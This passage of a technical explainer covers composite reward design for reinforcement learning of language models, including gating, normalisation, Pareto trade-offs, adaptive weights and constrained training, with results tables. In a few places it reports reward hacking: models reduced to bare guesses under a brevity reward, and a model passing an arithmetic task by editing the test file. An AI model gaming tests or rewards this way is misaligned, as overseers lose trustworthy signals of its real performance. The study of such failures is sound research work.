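| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL's captions were the most useful for answering questions, but they were three times as long as the original model's, and the judge rated them lower. BalCapRL improved scores on all three benchmarks for this model and for two others with 7 billion parameters.

Ye and colleagues report that separate normalisation outperformed ordinary GRPO. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of separate normalisation, because BalCapRL also has new reward components and a new length rule.

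The length rule also changes what the model learns from the language component. If three captions score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for language and a fourth gets zero for its length, the standardised scores are about +0.46, +0.50, +0.54 and −1.50, so nearly all of the signal is about length. If the fourth caption had an acceptable length and scored 0.92, the first three would get −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and a difference of 0.04 in a judge's language score would count as much as a large difference in accuracy.

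## What changes when a component pays only if the answer is correct?

Separate normalisation still lets a wrong answer earn reward for being short. Gating takes that reward away. If brevity is gated on correctness, its point counts only when the answer is right:

R = correctness + w × correctness × brevity

With a weight w of 1, the four possible answers score as follows. The advantages assume that they form one GRPO group.

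| Answer | Plain sum | Gated | Advantage, plain sum | Advantage, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 2 | +1.22 | +1.31 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.26 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.22 | −0.78 |

When the correctness and brevity rewards are simply added, the long correct answer gets the same total as the short wrong one. Giving the brevity reward only to correct answers prevents this, because every correct answer then scores higher than every wrong one, whatever the weight on brevity.

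Gating limits how much accuracy training can give up for brevity, but some loss is still possible. Suppose long attempts at a problem are right with probability p and short ones with probability q, and a correct short attempt earns a bonus of w. On average, a long attempt earns p and a short one earns q(1 + w), so the short attempt earns more whenever q is above p/(1 + w). With w at 1, training can favour short attempts that are right just over half as often as long ones. With w at 0.25, they must be right more than 80% as often. Under a plain sum with w at 1, a short attempt earns more than a long one even if it is never right.

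### A gated length reward for maths

Liu and colleagues tried gating on their 7-billion-parameter maths model, paying the length point only for correct answers within 4,000 tokens:

| Length reward | Algorithm | AIME accuracy | AIME over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Ungated | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
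| Gated | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| Ungated | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Gated | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy above its level before training. With GRPO, gating also improved AIME accuracy, but the average across benchmarks didn't change because accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four.

Over-length answers increased with both algorithms, most of all on AIME. This happened because the formula gives a wrong answer 0 at any length, so the model has little pressure to be brief on problems it usually fails.

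For GRPO, reducing the weight of the length reward worked better than gating it. With a weight of 0.25 and no gate, the model scored the same 53.3% on AIME, and only 4.9% of its answers were over the limit.

Changing the weight had a more predictable effect once the reward was gated. Lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers on AIME and MATH with both algorithms, whereas without gating it made little difference until the weight reached 0.25. With gating, correctness also dipped only slightly at the start of training and then recovered, instead of dropping sharply while the model learned to be brief.

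### Brevity without guessing

The gate made a much larger difference in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where a brevity reward had reduced a model's answers to bare guesses. Their gated reward is the formula above divided by 1 + w, which keeps the maximum at 1. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a brevity limit of 200 tokens:

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average tokens | Responses both right and short |
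|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Paid only if right and short | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated brevity | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

The gate kept most of the accuracy and cut the length by 44%. A stricter condition can fail completely, as the one in the third row did. That condition gives no reward for a correct answer that is too long, and before training only 0.3% of the model's responses were both correct and short. Full solutions therefore received almost no reward, while bare guesses were short and sometimes correct.

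Li and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, gated training settles on the behaviour that favours correctness for any positive weight on brevity. However, their model assumes that the two behaviours are equally likely to produce an answer that is both right and short. This excludes the trade-off described above, in which short attempts are right less often but earn the brevity point more often. The loss of about five points in the table may be such a trade-off.

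When the deliberately flawed component, which rewarded negative answers, was gated on correctness, the model solved 63.2% of problems, almost the same as when it was rewarded for correctness alone. Correct answers are rarely negative, so the model could gain very little by exploiting the gated component.

A developer also has to decide which component should be the gate. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each component alone and choose the one that moves the model least per token from its starting point. This test picked correctness every time. But it could also pick a component that the model never scores on, because that component wouldn't move the model at all. The component's mean score would reveal this problem.

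### Verma's smooth gate

Verma's search agent, which had lost held-out accuracy under a linear reward, later used a gate that opens gradually:

R = F1 + g × (wg × grounding − wc × cost − wr × redundancy − wa × invalid actions)

g = F1 × σ(F1)

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate takes these values:

| F1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate g | 0 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.468 | 0.731 |

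σ rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so multiplying by F1 alone would have much the same effect. The gate also applies to the penalties, so an agent with an F1 of 0 loses nothing for repeated searches or malformed tool calls.

The benefit of the smooth gate is graded credit. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 gets about 43% of the behavioural reward that a perfect answer would get, whereas a threshold would give all of it or none. Verma argues that the gate must be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward and use it only to scale the update. F1 also moves in jumps because it counts matching words, so a smooth gate would not make the reward differentiable.

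Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that multiplying by correctness is the same as gating on it if correctness is always 0 or 1. They also trained chat models on a reward model's continuous score, multiplied by a factor that falls as the response gets longer. When they replaced the multiplication with a length penalty that applied only above a quality threshold, every threshold they tried did worse than ordinary GRPO, and the responses became too short.

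They attribute this to the jump at the threshold. When a response's quality rises just past the threshold, the penalty starts to apply and its reward falls. But the threshold versions also applied the full penalty to every response above the threshold, while multiplication scales the penalty by quality, so the size of the penalty may also have mattered.

Verma's evidence for the gate comes from a set of comparison runs, some of them unfinished:

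| Change to the reward or training | Progress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Stopped at about step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive searching |
| Linear sum, no gate | Finished | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate, without a method for controlling exploration | Finished | Survived, but with erratic results |
| Constant gate instead of an adaptive one | Finished | Worst of the first four |
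| Grounding removed | Out of memory at about step 618 | Suggests that grounding matters |
| Cost penalty removed | Paused at about step 250 | No conclusion |
| Redundancy penalty removed | Not started | None |

Training with the linear sum did not collapse here, although Verma blames the linear sum for collapses elsewhere. The runs therefore support the gate more as a way to improve results than to prevent collapse. Even that support is limited, because the comparison includes no accuracy figures. The gated agent's best checkpoints averaged 28.2% exact match on six benchmarks, not far above the 26.8% that the linear-sum run had reached at step 500, but the two evaluations may not be comparable.

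### When almost every answer is wrong

If every rollout in a group is wrong, the gate sets every gated component to zero, so the group provides no training signal for them. At a 1% success rate, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight.

A brevity reward gated on correctness affects the GRPO update only when at least two rollouts in a group are correct and differ in length. If only one is correct, it gets the same advantage whether it is short or long, because GRPO's normalization cancels the size of a lone reward. At a 5% success rate, only about 6% of groups of eight contain two or more correct answers.

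In *FaithEyes* (2026), a project on visual reasoning with tools, the number of tool calls fell sharply towards zero and never recovered when the reward for tool use depended on a right answer. A larger share of the remaining calls also failed. Rewarding the share of tool calls that were helpful, whether or not the answer was right, avoided both problems. The paper attributes the problems to the model getting no reward for writing working code on hard questions. That accounts for the failed calls, but a missing reward doesn't by itself reduce tool use. Tool use may have fallen because attempts with tools were right less often than attempts without them.

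A gated bonus can also have little effect. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) added 0.1 to the reward for responses that used an image-cropping tool and answered correctly. For one model, tool use became only modestly better at correcting answers the model would otherwise have got wrong. For another, which could already use the tool, the pattern of learning hardly changed.

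One remedy is to teach the behaviour before relying on a reward for correct answers. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards tool use in the first stage of training and only answer accuracy in the second. Verma suggests imitation training, partial credit or easier problems first.

Another option is to leave some components outside the gate. *StructReward* (2026) uses this formula:

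R = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

The steps score measures how well the reasoning matches a reference, and the consistency score measures whether the last step agrees with the final answer. A wrong answer can still earn 0.10 for format, so the model can learn the format before it can solve the problems. A right answer earns at least 0.25, which is more than a wrong answer can earn for its format.

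### When almost every answer is right

In a group where every answer is correct, the gated component applies to all of them and alone determines which ones training favours. Because the advantages sum to zero, some correct answers become less likely, usually the longer ones. Li and colleagues, who scaled rewards by length in the chat experiments, show that this happens however small the length penalty is, and they exclude such groups from training.

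Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, calculate how large the effect can be under separate normalisation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right, but one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest. That answer's standardised scores add up to −2.47. In a group with four right, short answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A right answer can therefore be penalised more for a trivial difference in length than a wrong answer is for being wrong.

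Three models were trained on a mixture of maths, programming, instruction following and writing, with a gated length reward in every task and a gated reward-model score in writing. For all three, dropping the gated components raised the maths score by more than seven points, so the length reward had done harm in maths even though it was gated. Dropping them also lowered the writing score by more than four points.

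Their method, CONCUR, adjusts the standardised scores of each gated component in two ways, changing them as little as possible. A response with a higher main score can't get a lower gated score, and all responses with the maximum main score get the same gated score. Here are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Maths | Writing | Average, 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO with gated components | 41.3 | 62.3 | 54.3 |
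| CONCUR | 48.8 | 68.6 | 58.7 |

The maths gain has a drawback that the benchmarks don't measure. All correct maths answers now get the same length score, so the model has no incentive to choose a short solution over a long one. During training, the length scores of correct maths answers fell. If a developer added the length reward to save tokens, CONCUR removes much of its usefulness in maths.

### When the gate itself is wrong

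A grading error changes the reward more when other components depend on the grade. If a checker marks a short, correct answer wrong, the plain sum falls from 2 to 1, but the gated reward falls from 2 to 0. With gating, a wrong answer that the checker accepts also receives the other components.

This matters particularly when a model judge controls the gate. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) trained a model to write maths proofs, with one judge score for correctness and another for the quality of the reasoning. Without a gate, 34.2% of incorrect proofs scored at least 3 out of 5 for reasoning, so there was good reason not to reward reasoning alone. The model solved 21 of 46 test problems (45.65%) with a full gate, 19 (41.30%) when wrong answers could still receive some reward, and 18 (39.13%) with no gate. The full gate and no gate therefore differ by only three problems on a small test set. The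 researchers agreed with the automatic verdict on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out frequent errors.

In CONCUR's writing task, the main score also came from a judge. The improvement over GDPO was smaller when a different judge scored the same responses.

Multiplying two scores can protect against a faulty correctness check, because a score near zero on either one brings the reward near zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a test result by the score of a discriminator, a network trained to tell the model's outputs from example solutions. Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them in bug fixing, but multiplying did much better in an arithmetic task where the model could pass by editing the test file. The discriminator could detect the edited tests and bring the product close to zero, whereas under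 addition the model kept its points for passing.

### Plotting a gated component

The average of a gated brevity score is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are short. It can rise because the model gets more answers right, even if its answers are no shorter:

| | Right | Short, among right answers | Short, among all answers | Gated brevity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
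| Earlier | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Later, more accurate | 60% | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Later, more concise | 40% | 75% | 60% | 0.30 |

The two later runs have the same gated score for different reasons. Dividing the gated average by the share of right answers gives the second column, but only when correctness is 0 or 1. With Verma's gate, you would also need the F1 scores of the individual rollouts.

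The brevity score before gating shows what the model does when it is wrong. The average of that score over only the correct answers shows whether the gated reward is having the intended effect, and Leng and colleagues report this average for every gated component. The within-group spread should also cover only the correct answers, because a gated score can vary within a group just because some answers are correct and others are wrong.

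If a scoring function applies the gate internally, TRL logs only the gated score. Adding a second function with a weight of 0 that returns the raw score makes TRL log both without changing the reward.

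## Can fixed weights reach every worthwhile trade-off?

A developer who dislikes the result of one set of weights can retrain with another. Some trade-offs may still be unreachable, because no set of weights gives them the highest weighted total reward.

A policy is a way of responding, such as a trained model. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of score combinations that no available policy dominates, so moving along it to raise one component always lowers another.

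Suppose a model's answers earn separate scores for detail and brevity, and only three policies are available:

| Policy | Detail | Brevity | Total with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and thorough | 1 | 0 | w |
| B: very short | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C: medium | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the front. But either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never has the highest total. A developer who wants medium-length answers can't get them by adjusting the weights.

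### The standard claim and the reply

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), citing Roijers and colleagues (2013) and Hayes and colleagues (2022), states the general claim that fixed weights cannot reach every point on a non-convex front, meaning one with a dent in it. On a plot with one component on each axis, policies with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the total means moving the line outwards until it touches the last available policy. The line will touch A or B but never a point in a dent between them.

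This argument holds only if a policy can't choose at random. A policy that flips a coin between A and B averages 0.5 on both components, which dominates C. Changing the odds gives every point on the straight line from A to B, so the dent disappears and C is no longer on the front.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proved that the set of reachable average scores is convex, meaning it has no dents, when policies can act at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that positive weights can find the whole Pareto front when policies can act at random, but can miss parts of it if every policy must be deterministic. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for language models, assuming that the network can represent every distribution over responses and that training finds the maximum.

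Lu and colleagues also argue that a language model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. This non-linearity can make a good policy hard to find, but it doesn't by itself create a dent in the front, which depends only on which scores are reachable.

Language models normally sample their responses, so the reply applies to them. A model that always picks its most likely next token can't choose at random between acting like A and acting like B, but it can act like A on half of its prompts and like B on the other half. Over many similar prompts, the averages would be about the same as with random choice.

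### What survives the reply

The coin-flipping policy never gives a balanced answer. Half of its responses are long and half are very short, which may be worse for users than a medium answer every time. Whether a formula can express this preference depends on whether it combines the average scores or the scores of each response. Suppose the developer cares about the lower of the two scores:

| Policy | Lower of the two average scores | Average of each response's lower score |
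|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between A and B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, if every response scores 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin flip wins by the first measure and C wins by the second. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) calls the quantity in the last column the expected scalarised return. With a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A weighted sum therefore can't represent a preference for balance within each response.

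The coin flip is also unstable. If w is exactly 0.5, then A, B and every mixture of them have the same total, so nothing pushes the model towards equal odds. If w is 0.51, always choosing A is best. Lu, Herman and Yu show more generally that almost all weights lead to a corner of the reachable set rather than to a mixture along an edge.

One solution is to add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as entropy (a measure of randomness), which makes a mixture better than either extreme. With only A and B available and an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy chooses A 50% of the time when w is 0.5, 55% when w is 0.51 and 88% when w is 0.6. The common penalty for drifting from a reference copy has a similar effect, but it pulls the model towards that copy's mixture.

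Finally, training may not reach the mixture even if the network can represent it. RL reinforces whatever the model already does well, so a model that starts out mostly choosing A may stop trying B. Dents can also remain if developers run their policies without randomness. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs its policies this way on simulated city-planning problems, some with non-convex fronts, and uses a non-linear formula to approximate those fronts.

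### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues propose two algorithms that respond to the model's progress. They tested both mainly on an 8-billion-parameter model and competition maths, with 0/1 scores for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. A response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average of earlier rollouts, and clear if it marks its steps explicitly with words such as "first" and "second".

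The simpler algorithm uses hypervolume, which is the volume of score space that the best checkpoints so far dominate. After each training step, it measures how much the new checkpoint adds to that volume on validation problems. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(increase in hypervolume)

The multiplier lies between 0.5 and 2 and is the same for every component, so it never changes their relative weights. Under GRPO it shouldn't change the advantages either, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

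The other algorithm does change the weights. At each step it

1. computes a separate gradient for each component;
2. takes the dot product of each gradient with the sum of all the gradients, which is large when the component's gradient is long or points the same way as the others;
3. multiplies each weight by the exponential of a constant times that dot product;
4. rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

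The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. This makes sense if the model learned to be brief quickly but improved at maths more slowly. But the algorithm gives the developer no way to specify which trade-off they want.

These are the GRPO results with each set of fixed weights, given as accuracy and average response length in tokens:

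| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | Fixed, hypervolume experiment | Same weights plus multiplier | Fixed, gradient experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2%, 701 | 85.0%, 619 | 83.6%, 831 |
| Equal | 83.2%, 687 | 82.5%, 683 | 83.0%, 861 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7%, 650 | 84.0%, 731 | 83.5%, 842 |

The gradient-based algorithm reached 83.6% accuracy with 650-token responses. Fixed weights in the same experiment matched that accuracy, but with much longer responses. In the hypervolume experiment, however, fixed weights reached 83.7% with 650 tokens. The two experiments used different learning-rate schedules, and the gradient experiment effectively switched off the limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. These settings seem to have mattered about as much as the weights.

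The multiplier should have had no effect under GRPO, but response length fell by 82 tokens in one comparison and rose by 81 in another, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

With REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, changing the weights raised accuracy to 80.2%, compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weights, and also shortened the responses. The gradient-based runs took longer because they compute separate gradients. They averaged about 24 hours, compared with about 14 for the hypervolume runs on the same number of processors.

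Changing the weights during training doesn't necessarily make concave parts of the Pareto front reachable. If the weights settle, training is again maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on two other models whose accuracy fell whenever their responses got shorter.

Other methods use different signals to set the weights. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts them for difficulty, risk and overlap between components when training a medical model. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets them with COVER, which uses covariances and so avoids computing a gradient for each component.

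### Setting targets instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to say "at least 90% correct" than to choose a weight for correctness. Constrained training maximises one reward while keeping the others above set thresholds. Each threshold has a multiplier λ, which acts as a weight and changes during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (threshold − average score))

The multiplier λ rises while the model's average is below the threshold and falls once the average exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.9, an average of 0.8 and a step size of 0.5, λ rises by 0.05.

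In the three-policy example, suppose the developer wants as much detail as possible with an average brevity of at least 0.5. The ideal policy is the coin flip. While λ is below 1, A has the highest reward, so brevity is too low and λ rises. Once λ passes 1, B has the highest reward and λ eventually falls again. The model may swing between A and B, matching the right mixture on average over the run but not at any single checkpoint. Similarly, proofs for constrained training often guarantee convergence only for an average over the run.

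Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied this approach to composite rewards for language models. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward component measured how closely the reply matched a reference, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either component alone, the model's score on an evaluation based on other text metrics improved up to a turning point, which they call a proxy point, and then got worse.

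They then used proxy points as thresholds. In one version, the main reward keeps the model close to its starting point, while the multipliers push each component up to its proxy point and hold it there. This addresses exploitation directly, because the model is no longer rewarded for raising a component past the point where doing so is useful. But finding the thresholds requires an outside evaluation, and the best pair of thresholds differed from the two found by training on each component alone.

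Under GRPO, a multiplier's influence, like a fixed weight's, depends on how much its component varies, so raising the multiplier may fail to enforce the constraint. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) therefore standardise each score within the group before applying the multipliers. They also argue that summing the scores first changes the balance between the other components. Within a group, however, GRPO's division by the standard deviation only rescales the whole update, which leaves that balance unchanged.

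They tested this on grade-school maths, with brevity as the main reward and constraints on correctness, format and whole-number answers. The table gives correctness and average length in tokens:

| Model size | GDPO | Constraints, summed first | Constraints, standardised first | Constraints with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9%, 297 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 | 60.4%, 347 |
| 3 billion | 77.0%, 330 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 | 64.2%, 753 |
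| 7 billion | 76.8%, 127 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 | 89.1%, 328 |

The clearest evidence for constraints comes from the smallest model, which scored about eight points higher on correctness with constraints than with GDPO, at almost the same length. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 12 points but wrote twice as much, so it reached a different trade-off. With only one GDPO result per size, we can't tell whether a larger weight on correctness would have done as well.

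Girgis and colleagues also trained a driving model on a benchmark whose score drops to zero if the car breaks a safety rule, such as leaving the road. This is a strict form of gating. Training directly on that score lowered it from 0.65 to 0.61 on real driving scenes, while training with constraints raised it to 0.77. The constrained model could still learn from drives that broke one rule.

### Rewarding the weakest component

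Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the sum with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. If the ideal is 1 for every component, training minimises

the largest of w1(1 − r1), ..., wK(1 − rK)

With weights of 0.5, the largest shortfall is 0.5 for both A and B and 0.3 for C, so C wins. A high score on one component can't make up for a low score on another.

The maximum changes abruptly when a different component becomes the weakest, which makes it harder to optimise. A smooth version replaces it with

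μ × log(exp(w1(1 − r1)/μ) + ... + exp(wK(1 − rK)/μ))

where μ controls the smoothing. As *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, a small μ approaches the original maximum and a large μ approaches the weighted sum. In the example, lower values are better:

| Policy | Largest shortfall | Smooth, μ = 0.1 | Smooth, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.18 |
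| C | 0.30 | 0.37 | 7.23 |

C wins when μ is 0.1 and loses when μ is 10, so too much smoothing brings back the problem of the weighted sum.

The original version can also fail to reward an improvement in one component that leaves the others unchanged. With equal weights, average scores of 0.5 and 0.5 tie with 0.5 and 0.9, because the largest shortfall is the same. *DPRM* (2026), which applies the smooth formula to each sample from a generative model, adds a small weighted sum that favours the higher average.

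The results of these formulas depend on which scores the developer puts into them. With μ = 0.1, the smooth formula favours C when applied to each response's scores, but favours the coin flip, which gets 0.32, when applied to average scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend using averages because different weights can then select different mixtures, whereas a weighted sum leaves them tied. Their guarantees are for tasks with finite sets of states and actions, and don't show that GRPO would find these mixtures in a large language model.

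For average scores, the smooth formula amounts to a weighted sum whose weights change with the scores. With equal preferences and μ = 0.1, averages of 0.8 and 0.4 give the weaker component 88% of the weight. When the averages are equal, each component gets half. This makes the coin flip stable, because a drift towards A lowers the brevity score and so increases the weight on brevity.

A logarithm also favours the weaker score. *AP-GRPO* (2026), on reconstructing impaired speech, compares multiplying a coverage score by a second score with adding the logarithm of the coverage score to the second score. Multiplication gives little reward for better coverage when the second score is low, whereas with the logarithm that reward doesn't depend on the second score and is largest when coverage is poor.

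### What moving weights do to the curves

When the weights change, the aggregate curve can rise even if every component falls. With fixed positive weights this is impossible. Suppose the model's rewards are correctness and brevity:

| | Correctness | Brevity | Weights | Logged total | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Later | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

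The change in the logged total has two parts:

(old weights × changes in scores) + (new scores × changes in weights)

Here the change in scores lowers the total by 0.02, and the change in weights raises it by 0.15. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the same policy has a different value whenever the multipliers change. This affects PPO's training as well as its plots, because a value model that predicts the total has a changing target.

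A developer therefore needs to plot the weights next to the unweighted component curves and recompute the total for every step with one fixed formula. If that formula is a weighted sum, the developer can do this after the run from the component averages alone. If it is a product, a minimum or a smooth Tchebycheff score computed on each response, the developer needs the component scores of every rollout, because a mixture of A and B can have the same averages as C's balanced answers.

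In constrained training, the component's plot should show the threshold, and a plot beside it should show the multiplier. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rises while the model's harmfulness score is above the threshold and falls after the score drops below it. A multiplier that keeps rising suggests that the model can't meet the threshold or that the multiplier isn't having the intended effect.

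In Girgis and colleagues' driving experiment, when they summed the scores before normalising, the constraint on staying within the drivable area had nearly all the weight but still missed its target, while the car's progress along the route kept improving. For a simple grid game, they also plotted effective weights, which take each score's spread into account. These were larger and much noisier than the multipliers, and at one point the goal and the penalty for stepping on lava swapped ranks. A plot of the multipliers alone would not have shown this, because effective weights can change even when the multipliers don't.

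Changing the weights during training also makes it harder to choose a final checkpoint. A checkpoint may have the highest logged total only because an easy component had a high weight at that step, so checkpoints need to be compared on the fixed formula or a held-out metric.
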